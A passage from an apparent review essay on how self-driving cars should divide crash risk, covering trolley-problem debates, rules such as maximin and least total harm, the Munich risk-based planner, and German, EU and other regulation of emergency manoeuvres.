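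To guarantee that, cars would have to drive very slowly. Suppose a child could step out from behind a parked van two metres ahead, and the car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 13 kilometres per hour or less. With four metres to stop, the limit is about 20. Few people would pay for a robotaxi that passed every parked van at that speed, so companies accept some risk of hitting someone. A Waymo car collided with a child in January 2026. The Commission also wanted engineers to prevent dilemmas through design as far as possible, but accepted that some accidents would remain.

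In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) doubts that trolley cases happen often, because they require both an unavoidable crash and a car with enough control to choose who gets hurt. If the car's systems have failed, it probably can't choose where to steer. If it is going slowly enough to choose, hitting a wall may only injure the passenger, while hitting a pedestrian could still kill the pedestrian. If it is going fast enough for the wall to kill the passenger, it probably has too little control to choose. Himmelreich presents this as a worry and not a proof, because it depends on how cars are engineered and how traffic behaves.

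The argument counts against the classic dilemma, in which someone is certain to die either way. But the slow case still requires a choice between people. Braking in the lane is hardest to defend there, because the car may kill a child when swerving would only have broken its passenger's wrist.

Goodall accepts that most drivers will never be in a fatal crash, let alone one that gives them time to think. But he worries that critics who find trolley cases unrealistic will dismiss the whole subject, even though a car's position in its lane already shifts small risks from some people to others.

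*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) replies to several critics and argues that trolley cases would be useful even if they never happened. It compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law still predicts fairly well how many real gases behave. Trolley cases likewise simplify the world to show which features of an action matter morally. Critics object that real crashes involve risks, not certain outcomes. Keeling replies that a car can't work out the expected value of an action until someone has decided what makes an outcome good or bad, and that trolley cases help with that decision.

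In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake, in which case the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, who will die while the crowd survives. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake. If that is right, reducing harm isn't all that matters, and it may also matter whether the car kills people or merely lets them die. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) reports that philosophers still disagree about how useful such comparisons are.

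### When braking is clearly worse

Opponents of offsetting can cite Keeling's motorcyclist case, in which braking seems right even though more people die. But in that case the motorcycle threatens the crowd and the car is only nearby, whereas in most disputed cases the car itself is about to hit someone.

Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article started the philosophical debate about trolleys, thought the duty not to kill was stronger than the duty to help. On this view, a surgeon who kills one patient to save five breaks the stronger duty to fulfil the weaker one. The driver of a runaway tram will kill either five people or one, so he may steer towards the one. A self-driving car that can't stop is much more like the tram driver than the surgeon, because if it brakes and still hits five people, it has killed them.

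Hölzer points out that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name, later stopped believing that a bystander may divert the trolley. Her change of mind is less relevant to cars, because a bystander who does nothing kills nobody.

An absolute rule could forbid a small swerve even when it would greatly reduce the risk of serious injury. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour when a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead and freezes at the edge of its path. With the same reaction time and braking as before, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 23 kilometres per hour. Moving one metre sideways would avoid the pedestrian, and the tyres could easily manage it on a dry road. But the car would slightly cross the centre line, and a cyclist is approaching on the other side. If braking gives the pedestrian a 30% chance of serious injury and swerving gives the cyclist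 a one in 1,000 chance, then in 1,000 such emergencies braking would seriously injure about 300 pedestrians and swerving about one cyclist.

Nearly everyone would want the car to swerve, but a strict ban on trading one person's safety for another's would forbid it, because swerving would endanger the cyclist, who was in no danger before. Lawlor's rule would also forbid it if engineers took the rule literally, since almost any swerve in traffic puts somebody at slight risk.

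Defenders of braking could reasonably say that a risk of one in 1,000 is too small to count, but then somebody has to decide which risks are too small. If the limit is 1%, the car will swerve in this case, but it will brake if the cyclist's risk is 2%, even though braking would then injure 15 times as many people. Whoever sets the limit is deciding how much danger one person may face to spare another, which is the kind of decision that cars with no ethics setting were meant to avoid.

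Choosing to brake is still different from ranking people. Engineers can choose it without believing that anyone's life is worth less, and they don't know who will be in front of the car. However, they know that the danger will fall mainly on people in the road ahead, and that the occupant will usually be safer than in a car that steers into a wall. An empty car that braked in its lane and hit someone instead of a wall would also break the Commission's rules, which require cars to accept damage to property if this prevents an injury.

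A more defensible rule would have cars brake unless swerving is much safer overall and adds very little danger for anyone else. Engineers can't program this rule until someone sets numbers for "much safer" and "very little danger".

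## Which moral rule should divide the risk

How much safer a swerve has to be, and for whom, depends on the moral rule used to weigh the risks. The six main candidates are to minimize total harm, protect whoever is worst off, spread the risk evenly, spare uninvolved parties, give less weight to people who caused the danger, or put the occupants first.

A hypothetical case shows how the moral rules differ. A pedestrian steps out in front of a car with one passenger, and a cyclist is riding in the next lane. The car can brake in its lane (path A), swerve into a wall and perhaps still clip the pedestrian (path B), or swerve towards the cyclist (path C).

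| Risk of death | A: brake in lane | B: swerve into the wall | C: swerve towards the cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Passenger | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Cyclist | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Total | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Sum of the differences between each pair | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

### Least total harm

Under this rule, the car multiplies the probability of each injury by its severity, adds up the results for everyone, and takes the path with the lowest sum. Here the only injury is death, so the sum is the expected number of deaths, and the car swerves towards the cyclist.

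The best argument for the rule is that fewer people die. In 100 such emergencies, about 45 people would die if the car took path C, 52 if it braked and 60 if it hit the wall. The rule also counts everyone equally.

But it doesn't account for who bears the risk. Compared with braking in its lane, path C saves 45 pedestrians in those 100 emergencies but kills 35 cyclists and three passengers who would otherwise have lived. Saving seven more lives overall may not be enough to justify that to the cyclists.

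### Maximin

Maximin picks the path whose worst-off person fares best. The philosopher Derek Leben turned it into a procedure for cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), named after John Rawls. The car estimates each person's chance of survival on each path and then works through three steps:

1. For each path, it finds the lowest chance of survival.
2. It picks the path on which that lowest chance is highest.
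3. If paths tie, it sets the tied figures aside and compares the next-lowest. If nothing separates the paths, it chooses at random.

In the constructed case, the lowest chance of survival for anyone involved is 0.50 if the car brakes, 0.70 if it hits the wall and 0.65 if it takes path C, so the car hits the wall. Nobody then faces a risk of death above 0.30. Neither the pedestrian nor the cyclist can complain of bearing a heavy risk to keep other people's risks low.

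The strongest objection is that the rule ignores everyone except the worst-off person. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post about Leben's paper, gives an example. If a car brakes, it will hit four pedestrians, who each have a 5% chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, its passenger has a 1% chance. Under maximin, the car hits the pedestrians, because their 5% chance is better than the passenger's 1%. If everyone the car spares has a 99% chance of survival, braking kills 3.81 people on average and swerving kills 1.03. If the passenger had the 5% chance and the pedestrians the 1% chance, the car would swerve.

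Philosophical Disquisitions reports Leben's reply that any moral rule gives counterintuitive results somewhere if people follow it consistently. That is true, but it is a weak defence of a rule that would kill almost three more people to raise the lowest chance of survival from 1% to 5%.

Leben argues for maximin on the grounds that self-interested people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would choose it. In *Ethics for Robots*, he treats moral theories as attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested people. But someone with an equal chance of being the pedestrian, the passenger or the cyclist would face a 20% risk of death if the car hit the wall and a 15% risk if it took path C, so self-interest favours path C.

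*Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) describes maximin as a strategy for when the probabilities are unknown, but Leben's algorithm requires them. Leben could answer that people shouldn't treat their position as a gamble, because the worst-off person has to bear the actual result. That is a serious moral view, but not an argument from self-interest.

### Equal risk

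An equal-risk rule picks the path on which people's risks differ least. It is appealing because nobody bears exceptional danger for the sake of a lower total risk. A planner that only minimised the total could keep putting the same people at risk, if endangering them added least to the total.

"Equal" can mean several things, though. Geisslinger and colleagues add up the differences in risk between every pair of people. By that measure, braking is the least equal option at 1.00, and the wall and path C tie at 0.60. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, divides the differences by the total risk. It favours the wall, at 0.33 against 0.44 for path C, but only because the wall's total risk is higher, which is a poor reason for choosing it.

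The same problem appears in an example that Geisslinger and colleagues use against their own principle. On the first path, two people will certainly die. On the second, one person is unharmed and the other has a 1% chance of a trivial injury. An equal-risk rule selects the first path because both people face the same risk. No sensible designer would use this rule alone, though it could help to choose between paths with similar total risk.

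### Uninvolved parties and people who caused the danger

A rule protecting uninvolved parties excludes any path that would endanger someone who was safe, which rules out path C. Another rule is then needed to decide between braking and the wall. Minimizing total harm favors braking, while maximin favors the wall.

The best reason for this protection is that it lets people keep themselves safe by their own choices. A cyclist who has stayed out of danger can count on a car not to put them in it. In this case, the protection adds between 0.07 and 0.15 expected deaths per emergency.

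Another problem is that the cyclist's special protection would depend on what the car was doing a second before the emergency. Suppose the car was already moving into the cyclist's lane, with too little room, when the pedestrian stepped out. The cyclist was already in danger before the emergency, so the rule no longer excludes path C, even if all nine risks in the table are the same.

Weighting by responsibility gives less weight to the risk to anyone who helped create the danger. If a pedestrian crossed against a red light, the car might count only 80% of the pedestrian's risk. It seems fair that people who create a danger should bear more of it. Pedestrians may step in front of driverless cars because they know the cars will stop, and such a rule could also discourage that.

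Even a small discount can greatly increase the pedestrian's risk. If *r* is the discount, the total is 0.50(1 − *r*) + 0.02 for braking and 0.05(1 − *r*) + 0.40 for path C. The two are equal when *r* is about 0.16. With any larger discount, the car brakes, and the pedestrian's risk of death rises from 5% to 50%. That is a very harsh penalty for jaywalking, and the software would impose it without being able to distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who, in an example from the Munich planner's designers, is running from an attacker.

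### Putting the occupant first

Under strict occupant priority, only the risks to the passenger count, so the car brakes. The best moral argument for it is that people owe more to those in their care. A parent may save their own child before a stranger's, and a passenger who has handed over control can't jump clear or grab the wheel.

But a duty of care for one person doesn't usually permit unlimited harm to others. Strict priority would have the car brake even if the passenger's risk on path C were only 0.03, because the risk from braking is 0.02. The pedestrian also doesn't benefit from the ride.

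A milder version gives the passenger's life extra weight. The car then switches from path C to braking when the passenger counts for more than about 3.3 times as much as anyone else (0.77 on the Ethical Knob). But once the cyclist is off limits, even a car that counts everyone equally would brake, because braking has a lower total than hitting the wall.

### From emergencies to everyday risk

A car may never face an emergency like this one, but it will pass cyclists every day. An expert group that advised the European Commission treats dilemmas as the extreme end of risk management, where the probability of harm is very high. The other end includes everyday choices, such as where in its lane a car should drive between a cyclist and a truck.

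According to Geisslinger and colleagues, Google described in a 2014 patent how a car could position itself in its lane to minimise its own risk. They compare such software with bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles. The European Union banned bull bars because they made collisions more dangerous for pedestrians and cyclists.

Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist with a truck on its other side, and these are the risks of death per million passes (the numbers are invented, and the truck driver is in hardly any danger):

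| Room left for the cyclist | Cyclist | Passenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 metre | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 metres | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 2.0 metres | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

Least total harm, maximin and equal risk all lead to a gap of 1.5 metres, and only occupant priority leads to 1 metre. Over 100 million passes, about 200 more people would die with the 1-metre gap than with the 1.5-metre gap, though no single pass would look like a decision about anyone's life. Weighting by responsibility could justify 2 metres, on the grounds that the car creates most of the danger, but only if the passenger's risk were discounted by more than about 53%.

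A strict rule of protecting uninvolved parties would forbid overtaking altogether, because the cyclist would be safer if the car stayed behind. To allow overtaking, the rule has to become a limit on how much risk a car may impose.

In *Distributive Justice as an Ethical Principle for Autonomous Vehicle Behavior*, Dietrich and Weisswange (2019) also apply principles of fair distribution to driving beyond hazardous situations. They note that driver assistance systems already affect how vehicles behave in everyday traffic. Existing benchmarks are of limited help because the United Nations' models of a "competent and careful" driver cover events such as another car cutting in, where avoiding a crash benefits everyone.

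### The Munich planner

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have built several of these rules into working software. Their trajectory planner, described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), estimates every road user's risk on each candidate path. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go.

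Harm runs from 0 to 1. To estimate it, the software first calculates how abruptly a collision would change each party's speed:

Speed change of A = mass of B ÷ (mass of A + mass of B) × their relative speed

If an 1,800-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 25 kilometres per hour, the cyclist's speed changes by about 24 kilometres per hour and the car's by about 1. The software then uses a curve fitted to American crash records to convert the speed change and the point of impact into the probability of a serious injury. It uses one curve for pedestrians and cyclists and another for people inside vehicles. It ignores age, gender and property damage.

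The planner first checks which paths meet its requirements, including a maximum acceptable risk, and then compares them on risk, comfort and speed. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum, the car stays behind, however long the delay. The car may exceed the maximum only when every path does, and the planner then compares paths by risk alone.

The risk part of the cost function combines four principles:

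Risk cost = *w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × average difference in risk + *w*₃ × (greatest harm)^*γ* − *w*₁ × responsibility discount

The first three terms correspond to least total harm, equal risk and a version of maximin based on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, whereas Leben's version uses the chance of survival. An exponent *γ* of at least 1 reduces the influence of the maximin term. The discount multiplies each person's risk by their share of responsibility, from 0 to just under 1. Responsibility depends on whether they broke a traffic rule, how heavy their vehicle is and how much room they had to act.

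The printed formula divides the total risk by the number of people but doesn't divide the discount. With three people at risk and a responsibility of 0.5, the first and last terms together would reward the planner for endangering the responsible person. Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner should never do this, so the discount has to be divided by that number too.

They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car, and gave the remaining principles equal weight. For comparison, they ran a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk.

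Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less danger than the selfish one, while the risk to the car itself was similar. This is encouraging because it suggests that protecting people outside the car may add very little risk for those inside. But this comparison relies partly on the same risk estimates the planner was built to reduce. In the simulated crashes, which are a more independent test, the total harm to third parties was similar for both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

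The planner also has no term for uninvolved parties. In the constructed case, suppose any collision would be fatal and responsibility is left out, as in the tests. All three paths then tie on greatest harm, the wall and path C tie on equality, and path C has the lowest average risk. The car therefore swerves towards the cyclist if average risk has any weight, whatever the other weights are.

### Risk as other people see it

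Kirchmair and Paulo argued in a comment that the Munich planner took some principles out of context and that these principles can conflict. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) report this criticism in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* and add that the planner assesses risk only from the car's perspective. Their added criticism is partly unfair, because the planner's harm formula gives the cyclist and the car different figures. But the planner does leave out how well other people can predict what the car will do. A car that cuts in from another driver's blind spot may have correctly calculated that the gap is safe, while the other driver doesn't know that.

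Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that estimates this second kind of uncertainty and ran it in 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merging lanes and motorway traffic. The planner had three modes, which minimised only the car's own risk, only other people's risk, or the average of the two. At one T-junction, the car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle when minimising only its own risk, but waited for the vehicle to pass in the other two modes.

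Compared with the selfish mode, averaging raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The purely altruistic mode had the highest overall risk. It put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than averaging did. This counts against always putting other people first, at least in ordinary traffic. These are modelled risks, though, and the researchers set other people's uncertainty by hand because good models of it don't exist yet.

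### Scoring manoeuvres by people's reasons

People on the road care about more than the risk of injury. A cyclist may be safe but frightened, and a passenger may be late for work. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) scores a car's behaviour separately for each person with a stake in it. The idea comes from the theory of meaningful human control, which requires automated systems to respond to the reasons of the people concerned.

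Their example is a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road where overtaking means crossing into the oncoming lane. Each score runs from 0 to 1:

- The policymaker's score stays at 1 while the car keeps to its own side and falls as it crosses the line.
- The cyclist's score falls if the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays that close for more than 5 seconds.
- The driver's score falls once the car has spent more than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist.

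If any score drops below 0.7, the software looks for a new path and may temporarily relax the penalty for crossing the line. In a simulation, a car without this system followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the system, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after about 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook the cyclist and arrived in 18 seconds.

An engineer could tell from the scores why the car moved out, which is harder with a single combined cost. But the scores only show that there is a conflict, and Suryana and colleagues leave open how the car should resolve it. Giving everyone the same threshold also treats 12 seconds of impatience as seriously as a threat to the cyclist's safety. With the paper's settings, the cyclist's score drops below the 0.7 threshold when the car is about 6 metres away. No car can leave that much room when overtaking on a narrow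 road, so the manoeuvre that satisfied the driver had to put the cyclist's score below the threshold for a moment.

Experts seem to rank these reasons more clearly than the thresholds do. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists about a similar case, in which a commuter with an important meeting is behind a cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines. The experts consistently put safety first, were flexible about the traffic code, and weighed efficiency and comfort against other concerns. Ford and Stanford's rules would instead keep the car behind the cyclist, since no collision is imminent. Twelve of the 18 experts were academics and the rest worked in industry, so their ranking doesn't show what cyclists would accept.

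### Uncertain probabilities

All the risk-based rules need better estimates than cars can make. In the constructed case, the cyclist's estimated risk on path C is 0.35. The least-total-harm rule favours braking if the true figure is 0.43, and maximin favours path C over the wall if it is 0.29. An error of eight percentage points or less can change who gets hurt under either rule.

Errors in current software can be much larger. Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same prediction network as the Munich planner and found that the network "often gives physically impossible predictions", with too much confidence in the first moments. They replaced those predictions with a simpler calculation. The Munich planner also models only uncertainty about where other road users will go, so it wouldn't have accounted for the failure in Tempe, where Uber's software kept changing how it classified Elaine Herzberg.

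One remedy is to ignore differences smaller than the likely error. If the totals could each be wrong by 0.10, the car would treat 0.45 and 0.52 as a tie and decide for some other reason, such as keeping away from the cyclist. This makes the choice less dependent on false precision, but designers have to agree on what that reason should be.

### Comparing injuries with deaths

Leben's algorithm takes only survival into account. Suppose one path gives one person a 2% risk of death, and a second path is certain to paralyse ten people but kill none. Applying maximin to survival alone selects the second path, and that choice is plainly wrong. Geisslinger and colleagues say that Geoff Keeling raised a related objection to Leben in 2018, and that multiplying probability by harm answers it.

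That only moves the difficulty into the harm scale. In a trolley problem variant, Geisslinger and colleagues compare one death, with a harm of 1, with injuries to five people at 0.2 each. The totals are equal, so least total harm favors neither outcome, while maximin and equal risk both favor the injuries. If each injury scored 0.21, least total harm would favor the death. Few people could say whether a badly broken leg is worth 0.20 or 0.21 of a life, or whether such a comparison makes sense.

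The Munich team deliberately avoids judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. Its scale measures the chance of a serious injury, so a crash certain to break someone's thigh and one certain to kill them can both score close to 1. Treating the two alike is also a moral judgement, and probably one most people would reject. Any scale a regulator published would have to score them differently.

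### The helmet problem

A rule that accounts for injuries accurately can penalize people for protecting themselves. Suppose a car must hit one of two cyclists. The one wearing a helmet has a 20% risk of death if hit, and the other has a 30% risk. Under least total harm, maximin and equal risk, the car should hit the cyclist with the helmet.

Philosophical Disquisitions discusses this kind of incentive as an objection to Leben's algorithm and replies that such dilemmas are too rare to affect anyone's behaviour. A helmet will help in many more crashes than it causes. This is a good reply for emergencies, but it doesn't work if the car uses the same calculation on every trip.

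Suppose the car may pass any cyclist as long as the cyclist's risk of death does not exceed a fixed maximum. A crash is less likely to kill the cyclist with the helmet, so the car may pass that person with a collision probability 1.5 times as high. At the maximum, both cyclists have the same risk of death, so the helmet has not made its owner any less likely to be killed by that car. The car's passenger benefits instead by getting past sooner, while the cyclist with the helmet is more likely to suffer other injuries.

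The simplest solution is to make the software ignore helmets and use one estimate for all cyclists. The Munich planner does roughly this by distinguishing only between protected and unprotected road users. A car in the two-cyclist dilemma would then sometimes hit the person more likely to die. If it chose at random, the average risk would be 25% instead of 20%. The added risk seems acceptable to avoid making a helmet a reason to drive closer to someone.

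The Munich formula predicts less harm to people in heavy vehicles, so a planner may steer towards a large SUV rather than a small car. The SUV's owner, who might object that they paid for a safer vehicle, has a much weaker complaint than a helmet wearer would, because a heavier vehicle makes crashes worse for everyone it hits, while a helmet endangers nobody.

### Disagreement over weights

Combining the rules avoids some of their worst results, but someone must decide how much weight each rule gets. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights to a social consensus, starting with studies of what users prefer. They suggest that countries or even individuals might choose different weights.

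The tests give the moral principles equal weights, but one principle can still dominate the others. Suppose a collision has a probability of one in 10,000 and a harm of 0.5. The risk is 0.00005, but the greatest-harm term ignores probability, so it starts at 0.5. Setting its exponent, *γ*, to 10 reduces the term to about 0.001, which is still about 20 times the risk. An engineer who adjusts *γ* can therefore change which principle dominates without changing the weights that the public has debated.

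People could instead agree on an order of priority, such as first excluding paths that seriously endanger bystanders and then minimising total harm. This avoids trading a bystander's safety for small gains to everyone else, but people would still have to set a numerical threshold for serious danger.

Disagreement about the rules also matters more in some situations than in others. When the car overtakes the cyclist beside the truck, least total harm, maximin and equal risk all favour leaving 1.5 metres, so any mixture of the three gives the same answer. In the emergency with the wall, the rules favour different actions, and no choice of weights will satisfy everyone.

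## What the law settles and what it leaves to engineers

Lawmakers have ruled out a few ways of dividing risk between people, and manufacturers decide most of the rest. Germany has gone further than most countries. In 2021 its parliament passed the first comprehensive national law on Level 4 cars, and a year later the transport ministry added detailed technical requirements. But German law doesn't specify the weights a trajectory planner needs to choose between braking, hitting a wall and swerving towards a cyclist.

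### Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act

Under section 1e, every car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system. Kirchmair translates the three requirements for this system, which in short are:

- The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, such as a life or a piece of property, it must consider how important each one is, and human life comes first.
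- If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

These requirements make some cases easy. An empty car that can hit either a child or a wall must hit the wall, and carmakers may not program a car to spare the young or the fit over others when it cannot avoid harming someone.

Parliament left out the Ethics Commission's proposed general ban on offsetting and its rule that people who create traffic risks may not sacrifice uninvolved parties. It also didn't require cars to save as many people as possible. In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) find it plausible that the act forbids counting lives anyway, given the Commission's view and the Constitutional Court's rulings. Kirchmair thinks the omission leaves the decision to private companies. Engineers can therefore find support both for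 and against counting five people as more than one.

Kriebitz and colleagues also ask what counts as a personal characteristic. Age and gender clearly do, but it is less clear whether having just crossed against a red light does. If it does, it would be illegal in a dilemma case for the Munich planner to give less weight to people who caused the danger. If it doesn't, a carmaker may give a jaywalker's life less weight than a law-abiding cyclist's.

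The word "unavoidable" is also hard to apply. Germany's traffic code requires drivers to take special care around children and older people, so in everyday driving a car should take account of age. Once danger to somebody's life is unavoidable, the car must ignore age. But planning software works with probabilities, so someone has to decide how likely a collision must be before it counts as unavoidable. A car with an 80% chance of hitting one of two people would still be allowed to favour the child if an engineer set the threshold at 90%, but not if the threshold were 70%.

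### The rule on occupants

The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a decree by the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, contains what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", a response to a Mercedes manager's statement in 2016. Under this rule, if a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it may not treat protecting those people as less important than protecting its occupants.

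Engineers can easily write this rule into a cost function by keeping the weight on an occupant's life no higher than the weight on anyone else's. The rule excludes strict occupant priority and any setting above 0.5 on the Ethical Knob, whoever chose it, but a car may still prioritize people outside over its occupants. The decree also gives the "highest priority" to the safety of all road users, all uninvolved third parties and all occupants, which doesn't help a planner that has to choose between them.

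A carmaker could also obey the rule on paper and still favour occupants. The planner that measured a crash by the change in the car's own speed rated hitting a child as less severe than hitting a wall. This would clearly violate the purpose of the rule, but an inspector who looked only for unequal weights would miss it because the planner assigned no weights to people's lives.

### After the car has stopped

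German law also covers part of what happens after a collision. Once a car without conventional controls has reached a minimal risk condition, it may leave that condition only if its technical supervisor, a human who oversees it remotely, initiates this. The supervisor can switch off the autonomous function or approve a manoeuvre. A supervisor is far too slow to intervene in the last second before an impact, but can prevent a second injury afterwards.

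The act might not have helped the woman whom Cruise's car dragged in San Francisco. It defines a minimal risk condition as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. Cruise's car had stopped, but it moved again to reach such a place. A rule against moving after hitting a person until a human has checked under the car would have covered the crash directly.

### Three conditions for swerving

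The clearest rule on swerving comes from the United Nations. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems at Level 3. As Hölzer summarises it, a car facing an imminent collision may swerve only if it meets three conditions:

1. Swerving is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users.
2. Swerving doesn't cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
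3. Swerving doesn't force a vehicle in the target lane to brake so hard that the situation becomes unmanageable.

Hölzer thinks section 1e implies a similar test, because a swerve doesn't count as reducing harm unless the car can predict the result well enough. He also argues that the difference between Levels 3 and 4 hardly matters in an emergency, because the driver has no time to take over.

Engineers still need numerical thresholds to apply these conditions. In the earlier example, a car could save a pedestrian by slightly crossing the centre line, but this gave an oncoming cyclist a one in 1,000 chance of serious injury. Whether that swerve "causes a collision" depends on how small a probability the engineer may ignore. The first condition is also ambiguous, because a swerve can carry less total risk than braking but put one person in more danger.

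The regulation also applies to few cars. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), reports that Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop their Level 3 systems because of high costs and low demand.

### Rules outside Germany

The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles resembles the German rules. Under the emergency requirements Kirchmair quotes, a car must brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. It may not weigh people by personal characteristics or put life inside the car ahead of life outside. It should also take account of how vulnerable the road users involved are, which section 1e doesn't mention. That could justify leaving a cyclist more room than a truck, but the regulation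 doesn't specify how much more. As of May 2026, EU type approval for Level 4 was available only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles, according to the Bundestag's researchers.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was still a draft at the start of 2026. It would require manufacturers to submit a safety case like Waymo's and leave it to them to show how their cars handle critical situations.

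Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, so ministers could use it to set a rule for dilemma cases. The act aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall with them than without them. A fleet could meet the second aim while making cyclists less safe, if other people gained more safety than cyclists lost. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* criticises tests of this kind because a single figure for net risk can hide an unfair result. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

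In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on dilemma cases in 2023. Arizona, for example, requires a driverless car to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails, but has no rule on whom the car should protect. *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) describes federal guidance as voluntary and state rules as uneven, with California much stricter about testing than Arizona or Texas. Scholars and policymakers were still debating whether to make federal performance standards mandatory and how much safety data companies should disclose.

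China has allowed driverless vehicles through pilot programmes, and its cities write many of the operating rules. Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulation, the owner or manager of a driverless car must compensate the victim when the car is at fault, and can then claim from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. This liability rule does not settle whom the car should protect in a collision.

### Legal language and numerical code

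Leon Sütfeld, Joshua Bronson and Kirchmair argued in 2025 that German and EU rules are too vague to constrain a planner. They worked through three traffic scenarios in which ethical, legal and practical claims conflict, and asked what the law required of the car. According to their abstract, which SAFER published, the rules "fail to guide or limit automated vehicle behavior in any meaningful way".

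A judge can apply a rule like "reduce harm" by looking at what happened and deciding whether the driver acted reasonably, but a vehicle's planning software has to compare possible harms beforehand, using incomplete sensor data and uncertain predictions. The rules mostly don't cover this uncertainty. If the regulator doesn't set the numbers needed to compare harms, the manufacturer has to make that ethical decision, which affects public safety.

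*Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* describes a similar problem in ordinary traffic law, where ambiguous wording leads different companies' cars to behave differently. If two companies disagree about a safe following distance, anyone can measure the difference in how their cars drive, but a disagreement about how much weight to give a cyclist's life may stay hidden for years.

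Sütfeld and colleagues go too far when they deny that the rules limit cars in any meaningful way. The rule on occupants excludes half the settings on the Ethical Knob, and the ban on personal characteristics excludes several preferences popular on the Moral Machine. Their argument is much stronger for choices between strangers or between ways of measuring harm.

### Three paths under German law

The hypothetical emergency with a pedestrian, a passenger and a cyclist is a useful test of their argument. The car can brake (path A), hit the wall (path B) or swerve towards the cyclist (path C). All three paths endanger human life, so the rule that puts life before property doesn't favour any of them. The ban on considering personal characteristics doesn't either, because the planner has no information about anyone's age or health.

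| Requirement | A: brake | B: wall | C: cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce harm, measured as expected deaths | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.45 (best) |
| Reduce harm, measured as the highest risk to anyone | 0.50 | 0.30 (best) | 0.35 |
| Ignore personal characteristics | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Swerve only if it endangers nobody | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The last row is a strict interpretation of the decree. Cars must avoid collisions if they can do so by emergency braking or an evasive manoeuvre that endangers nobody. In this case, braking may still kill the pedestrian, and both swerves endanger someone. The decree doesn't specify whether the car may make a dangerous swerve in that situation.

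Each answer has some support in the text. Another provision requires the car to weigh the risks to everyone affected and then make a suitable manoeuvre, "in particular" braking or evading. If a car could never evade when doing so endangered somebody, it would have much less to weigh. But that provision is subject to the annex, which contains the wording about harmless evasion, and this supports the strict interpretation.

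German criminal law counts against path C. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* discusses the driver of a full school bus who can avoid a fatal obstacle only by running over a pedestrian on the pavement. The law may excuse the driver, but it doesn't justify hitting the pedestrian, however many children that saves. A company that programmed its cars to swerve at the cyclist would be choosing the same kind of unjustified act in advance, without the driver's excuse.

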